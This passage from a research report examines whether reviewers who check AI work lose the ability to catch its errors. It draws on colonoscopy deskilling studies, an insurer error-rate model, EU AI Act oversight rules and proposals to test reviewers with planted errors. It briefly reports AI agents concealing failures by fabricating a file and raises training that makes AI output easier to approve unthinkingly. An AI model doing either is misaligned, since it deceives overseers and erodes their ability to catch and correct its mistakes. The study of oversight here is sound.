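There is no clear trend. The total for the second wave is slightly inflated because 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest. Weighting each problem equally gives averages of 75%, 72% and 73%.

The figure of 47.8% for accuracy on the hardest problem in the third wave may be wrong, however. Another table in the same paper and a companion paper, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), both give 13.0%. If 13.0% is correct, three of 23 people solved the problem rather than 11, and overall accuracy in the third wave was about 63%. Accuracy would then have fallen, though mostly on that one problem.

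Hümmer and colleagues also report that people became less confident in their ability to check answers. Across the three waves, the share who felt able to do so went from 85.7% to 91.4% to 68.1% for difficult problems, and from 65.0% to 72.7% to 59.1% for complex problems. These percentages can be misleading because there were so few participants. For example, the apparent fall on complex problems between the first and third waves is a change from 13 of 20 people to 13 of 22.

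People left and joined between waves, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the third group may have been less confident from the start. Even if individuals did lose confidence, they may have become more realistic about how hard it is to check an AI's answer, which could make them more careful. The study had no comparison group, and Hümmer and colleagues say their design can't establish causes.

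The accuracy scores don't measure either ability the insurer wants to compare. People could use ChatGPT, so the scores don't show how well they would have done alone. The scores also don't show how well people caught ChatGPT's errors, because the researchers scored only the submitted answers. A wrong answer might be a ChatGPT mistake that the person missed or the person's own mistake. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future research could test whether people can identify errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

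### The Polish colonoscopy study and its critics

The most discussed evidence from real work is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). At the end of 2021, four centers introduced AI for finding polyps. From then on, doctors used it in only some colonoscopies, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

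The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the earlier period to 22.4% of 648 in the later one. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the six-point fall. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period.

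The centers randomly assigned dates to AI or no AI, which would allow a fair comparison between colonoscopies with and without AI in the later period. But the claim about deskilling depends on comparing the earlier and later periods, and the random assignment doesn't help with that comparison.

Critics have raised other objections besides the small number of doctors and the differences between the earlier and later patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon as they drew the instrument out (the withdrawal time). If doctors inspected more quickly after the AI arrived, they might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was concerned that doctors might put less effort into their own decisions once AI is available. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The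 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says a genuine loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the finding that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The result for advanced growths is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are rarer than adenomas in general and a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in their detection.

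The paper also cites a trial by Ladabaum and colleagues in which the same kind of AI did not improve detection. That makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on the AI, although people can pay less attention when they have an aid even if it isn't much use.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

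The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and third phases. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. By the researchers' count, six of the 13 doctors got worse between those phases, five got better and two stayed the same.

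The trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after the AI was removed runs from about 23% to 31%. A fall of three or four points would fit both this result and the Polish one, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They also counted different things, since the Norwegian measure leaves out small adenomas and includes other kinds of polyp.

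Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when each study tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any deskilling might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make the Polish results more relevant to the insurer, because its reviewers will keep using AI every day.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much, and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The AI did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

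The trial had no parallel group of doctors who never used AI. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, whose third phase came on average 17 months after their first. They probably improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the third phase.

A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt Pedersen and colleagues' explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single center for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, so doctors used it in some colonoscopies and not in others, much as in Poland. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

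Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. If alternating between AI and unaided work were enough to cause the decline in Poland, a similar decline should have appeared here. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors can gain or lose skill over such a long period for reasons unrelated to AI. The patients examined without AI cannot serve as a comparison group of doctors, because their doctors also used AI in other rooms.

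A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. In the rooms without AI, doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimeters or larger, and they found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Missing a more serious growth as a result would be an error of omission, which is closer to the question of whether people catch what an AI misses.

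However, the letter compares patients examined with and without AI rather than doctors' performance over time, so it doesn't show a decline. Invasive cancers are also usually harder to miss than small polyps. More patients with cancer may have been examined in the rooms without AI, even though the two groups were well matched on other characteristics.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, however, programmers learned less with an AI assistant. Both studies concern learning a skill rather than losing one, and six doctors are too few to support a general conclusion.

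Detection rates without AI don't measure how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to examine colonoscopies done with the AI on, count the growths it failed to mark, and count how many of those the doctor found. A doctor who has come to wait for the AI's boxes on the screen might miss those growths but still search carefully when the AI is off.

### No repeated test with planted AI errors

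A brief search of recent preprints found no study that planted AI errors repeatedly over weeks or months and compared AI users with people working without AI, though one may exist. Such a gap would not be surprising, since most of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review did not account for repeated use.

Some earlier studies used parts of this design. The *BMJ* trial repeatedly gave the same peer reviewers papers with planted errors, but did not involve AI. *Looks Fine to Me* planted silent errors in an AI agent's code in two rounds, but did not follow people through months of ordinary use. Combining these features should be feasible, though keeping a comparison group away from AI gets harder as more people use AI daily.

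No study has yet directly tested whether long use of AI makes people worse at catching its errors. The Polish study gives some reason for concern about unaided work, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies give reasons to doubt that a decline is inevitable. None of them shows what happened to error-catching, which might have declined even where unaided work did not.

A study that fills this gap would also need to keep some planted errors the same throughout, because people who use an ordinary chatbot for six months may well get a new model partway through, with errors that are harder to spot.

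| Study | Measured unaided work? | Measured catching AI errors? | Control group without AI? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Yes, judging new items | No, and items the AI misjudged were left out | No | 4 weeks |
| *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* | No, people could use ChatGPT | No, only confidence in checking | No | About 6 months |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, finding adenomas | No | No | 3 months before AI and 3 months after |
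| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, finding polyps of 5 mm or more | No | No, doctors served as their own controls | About 3½ years in total |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | Yes, finding adenomas | No | No, the same doctors worked with and without AI | 3 years |

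## From detection rates to whether people can still oversee AI

A company that has people check its AI's work mainly wants to know how many mistakes still get through. The detection rate can't answer this alone, because the number of escaped errors (AI errors that are still in the work after human review) also depends on how many errors the AI makes:

Escaped errors = AI error rate × (1 − share of errors reviewers correct)

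Errors in the finished work = escaped errors + errors reviewers introduce

The first formula uses the share corrected because a reviewer can notice an error and still leave it in.

Suppose an early version of the insurer's AI gets 10% of drafts wrong and reviewers correct 60% of the errors, so 4% of claims go out with an AI error. A later version gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers correct just 30% of those errors, so 1.4% of claims go out with one. Customers are better off, but reviewers now remove errors from only 0.6% of all drafts, down from 6%. Managers who watched only the final error rate would see an improvement and miss the drop in the share of errors that reviewers correct.

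The weaker check would matter most if a faulty update brought the old error rate back:

| | Drafts with an AI error | Errors corrected | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Later version | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Later version after a faulty update | 10% | 30% | 7% |

Reviewers can also introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of correct drafts. With the early version, they spoil 0.9% of all drafts but fix 6%, so review prevents far more mistakes than it causes. With the later version, they spoil 0.98% and fix only 0.6%, so the insurer would make fewer mistakes if it sent every draft out unchecked.

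The correction rate in the formula should come from live work if possible. In the mammography comparison, estimating missed cancers from the radiologists' laboratory results would have given less than half the true number.

### Severe errors

The average also doesn't show which errors reviewers miss. Suppose 0.2% of drafts from each version of the AI contain a severe error, such as refusing a valid claim from a family whose house is uninhabitable. If reviewers correct severe errors at the same rate as others, the share of claims that go out with a severe error rises from 0.08% to 0.14%.

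Per 100,000 claims, escaped errors of all kinds fall 65%, from 4,000 to 1,400, but severe ones rise from 80 to 140. If a severe error costs the insurer $50,000 and any other error costs $500, the total cost rises 28%, from about $6.0 million to $7.6 million.

Reviewers may not correct severe errors at the average rate, though. They may correct more of them because the consequences are striking, or fewer because severe errors are rare. The rate can't be measured quickly in live work, because a reviewer who handles 400 drafts a month would see fewer than one severe error in that time. The insurer should plant enough severe errors to report a separate rate for them.

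### Errors that automatic checks miss

Many companies also run automatic checks, and people add little if they catch only what the software would have caught anyway. Suppose the insurer's software catches 80 of every 100 errors. Two reviewers check the same drafts:

| | Caught, among the 80 the software catches | Caught, among the 20 it misses | Errors that escape both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 58 | 2 | 18 |
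| Reviewer B | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Reviewer A detects 60% of the errors and Reviewer B only 30%, but Reviewer B prevents far more harm. The insurer should therefore run its planted errors through its automatic checks and report how many of the errors that pass are caught by reviewers.

The same question arises when one AI checks another's work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. An AI that misunderstood a requirement while writing code may well misunderstand it again while reviewing it, though the survey did not measure this. If it does, the human reviewer has to catch the errors that the AI missed both times.

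### How much AI work people have to check

The best current figures on review workloads come from software. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites data from Meta, where the average number of significant lines in a code change submitted by a person grew by 106% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Together, these figures suggest that each developer now produces about three times as much code, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

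Other companies seem to have the same problem. In the survey Kerner describes, half the respondents said that developers were submitting at least 25% more changes than before they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in this result.

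Academic research also finds that AI adds to the burden of code review. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, combined 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Reviewers had more and bigger changes to check, and the people submitting them did not always take responsibility for the code. Developers who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this doesn't show that it is useless.

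A similar increase in how much insurance reviewers have to check, which these figures don't measure, could cancel out the benefit of a better AI. With the early version, 1,000 drafts led to 40 escaped errors. If the later version produces 3,000 drafts in the same time and 1.4% go out with an error, 42 errors escape. A reviewer whose load rose from 20 drafts to 60 in an eight-hour day would also have eight minutes for each draft instead of 24.

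### What oversight needs besides detection

Reviewers' ability to catch errors is useful only if they also have time, information about what the AI did, authority to overrule it, and willingness to act on their doubts.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers some of these conditions in its guidance *Human review*. It recommends that organizations give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training, and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also recommends logging every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons.

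These conditions have to be met in practice, not just on paper. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the ICO found that many employers that use automated recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. A recruiter who could spot a bad rejection can't prevent it unless someone asks them to review it before the applicant is told.

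Reviewers may find it particularly hard to get the information they need to oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking the final output can't reliably catch an agent's mistakes, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them. Agents may also conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find. If the insurer's AI could pay claims itself, a reviewer would have to stop a wrong payment before it went out. A test that uses finished drafts would not measure how well the reviewer does that.

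Willingness depends partly on incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work if they benefit from its approval, and that employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking. A reviewer who gets a bonus for closing claims quickly has a reason to ignore a vague suspicion.

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of errors in a test. At work, a daily quota leads them to approve a quarter of the drafts unread, which lowers the rate to 45%. Managers then reverse one in ten of their corrections to avoid customer complaints about delays, which lowers it to 40.5%. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, about 6% of drafts go out with an error, instead of the 4% expected from the test, although the reviewers are as skilled as the test showed.

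Passing a test with planted errors is therefore at most a necessary condition for good oversight. Reviewers who miss most errors when they have time, the full claim file and a warning that some drafts are wrong are unlikely to do better on a busy workday. But passing shows only that they can catch errors under those test conditions. Failing isn't always conclusive either, because reviewers may do badly on old errors that the AI no longer makes or, like Reviewer B, catch few errors overall but most of those that the software misses.

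### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This category covers certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance, but probably not drafting decisions on flood claims.

The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

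- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

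According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though a company that wants to compare reviewers' behavior over a year would have to keep them longer.

None of these duties on oversight applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

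| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025, amended in July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

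The duty on AI literacy already applies, but the July amendment weakened it. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under the new text, they have to take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Articles 4, 14 and 26 don't require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, requiring that people be able to detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since research on earlier kinds of automation found that neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. Even if a provider explained the risk clearly and a company assigned trained people with the power to overrule the system, those people could still miss most of its mistakes.

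A company could use planted errors to show that its overseers have the competence Article 26 requires, and future standards might define effective oversight more precisely. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard on quality management came out that month and that the other standards for high-risk systems were still being developed.

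The ICO's guidance goes slightly further than the EU articles. It suggests, but does not require, "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. This resembles a test with planted errors.

### Testing reviewers as part of the job

Mitchell and colleagues want planted errors, which they call canaries, to become a routine check on people who oversee AI agents, much as airports show screeners false threats. If an overseer misses one, the employer can give them a break, move them to other work, or retrain them. These checks don't depend on the overseers' own judgment, so they still work when that judgment has declined.

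This is a sensible proposal, but Mitchell and colleagues go too far in calling missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement". A reviewer who has always caught 80% of errors will miss one in five without having declined at all. The insurer needs a rule that allows for this. Suppose it plants four equally difficult errors a month for each reviewer:

| Rule for intervening | Chance of flagging a reviewer who still catches 80% | Chance of flagging a reviewer who has fallen to 50% |
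|---|---|---|
| Any miss in a month | 59% | 94% |
| Five or more misses out of 12 in three months | 7% | 81% |

The first rule would flag most steady reviewers every month. The second is much fairer but takes longer to reveal a decline, and about three out of 40 steady reviewers would still trigger it by chance in any three-month period. A break is minor enough to offer after a single miss, but the insurer should wait for a pattern before sending anyone for retraining.

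The right response also depends on why the reviewer missed the errors. A break may help a reviewer who is tired, but it won't help one who has forgotten about a flood exclusion.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking ordinary behavior, such as whether review times fall or people disagree with the AI less often. These signals need no planted errors but are harder to interpret. For example, if reviewers send back 60% of faulty drafts and no correct ones, and the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the share of all drafts they send back falls from 6% to 1.2%, even though they still catch the same proportion of errors.

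Mitchell and colleagues warn of two problems with monitoring reviewers. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers may reuse the data for purposes such as performance reviews. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. Reviewers might learn what planted errors look like and search for those, or send back anything doubtful so that they never miss one. Managers who want good scores could plant easy errors. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how best to handle these trade-offs.

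The insurer can reduce the second problem by including correct drafts, counting false alarms and having someone outside the team choose the errors. The surveillance problem is harder to solve. During its study, the insurer can promise not to judge individuals by their results, but a routine check has to judge them to decide who needs retraining. The insurer could show individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer, leave those results out of decisions on pay and promotion, and give managers only team averages.

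Routine tests should also wait until the year-long study is over, because they give reviewers feedback on what they missed.

### Three objections to the warning

Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", suggests that oversight will get worse unless employers and developers intervene. The researchers answer three objections to their position.

The first is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are harder to oversee than search engines. They also cite people's own reports of declining attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither measures whether people catch errors, and brain activity during a task with AI doesn't show a lasting loss. Their better argument is that AI changes too quickly for people to keep up, though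 this too depends on the circumstances. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent errors after seeing their first results, while students who got no feedback on a bad assistant became no warier of it. People may well adapt where they learn about the errors they missed, but many reviewers don't learn about them.

The second objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and records of the AI's reasoning, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but argue that they aren't enough. People rarely study explanations closely, and explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. No interface can remove the fatigue of approving things all day or make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. This reply is convincing, and it is supported by the finding that incomplete explanations made programmers more confident but no more accurate. But tools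 may help more than Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Lim and colleagues' participants found the faulty step in an AI solution far more often with some layouts than with others. An insurer might gain more by changing the layout of its drafts than by retraining its staff.

The third objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as AI systems become better aligned, or reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules still require oversight. They add that developers often train AI on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever looks fluent, training may produce systems whose work is easier to approve without thinking, which would weaken oversight further.

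That last point is plausible, and developers could also use planted errors to identify people who miss many of them and give those people's approvals less weight. The legal reply is weaker because a rule can require oversight that doesn't work. A simpler answer is that even an AI that tries to apply the policy faithfully can make mistakes, such as misreading an adjuster's report.

But the objection has some force even if the AI makes mistakes. If the insurer's AI gets 2% of drafts wrong and reviewers correct 30% of those errors, reviewing every draft does more harm than good once reviewers introduce errors into more than about 0.6% of the correct ones. For small, routine claims, the insurer might reasonably stop checking every draft and spend the time on claims where mistakes would be severe. Its reviewers would then see fewer drafts but need more skill for each one, so the insurer would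 have even more reason to test whether they still have that skill.
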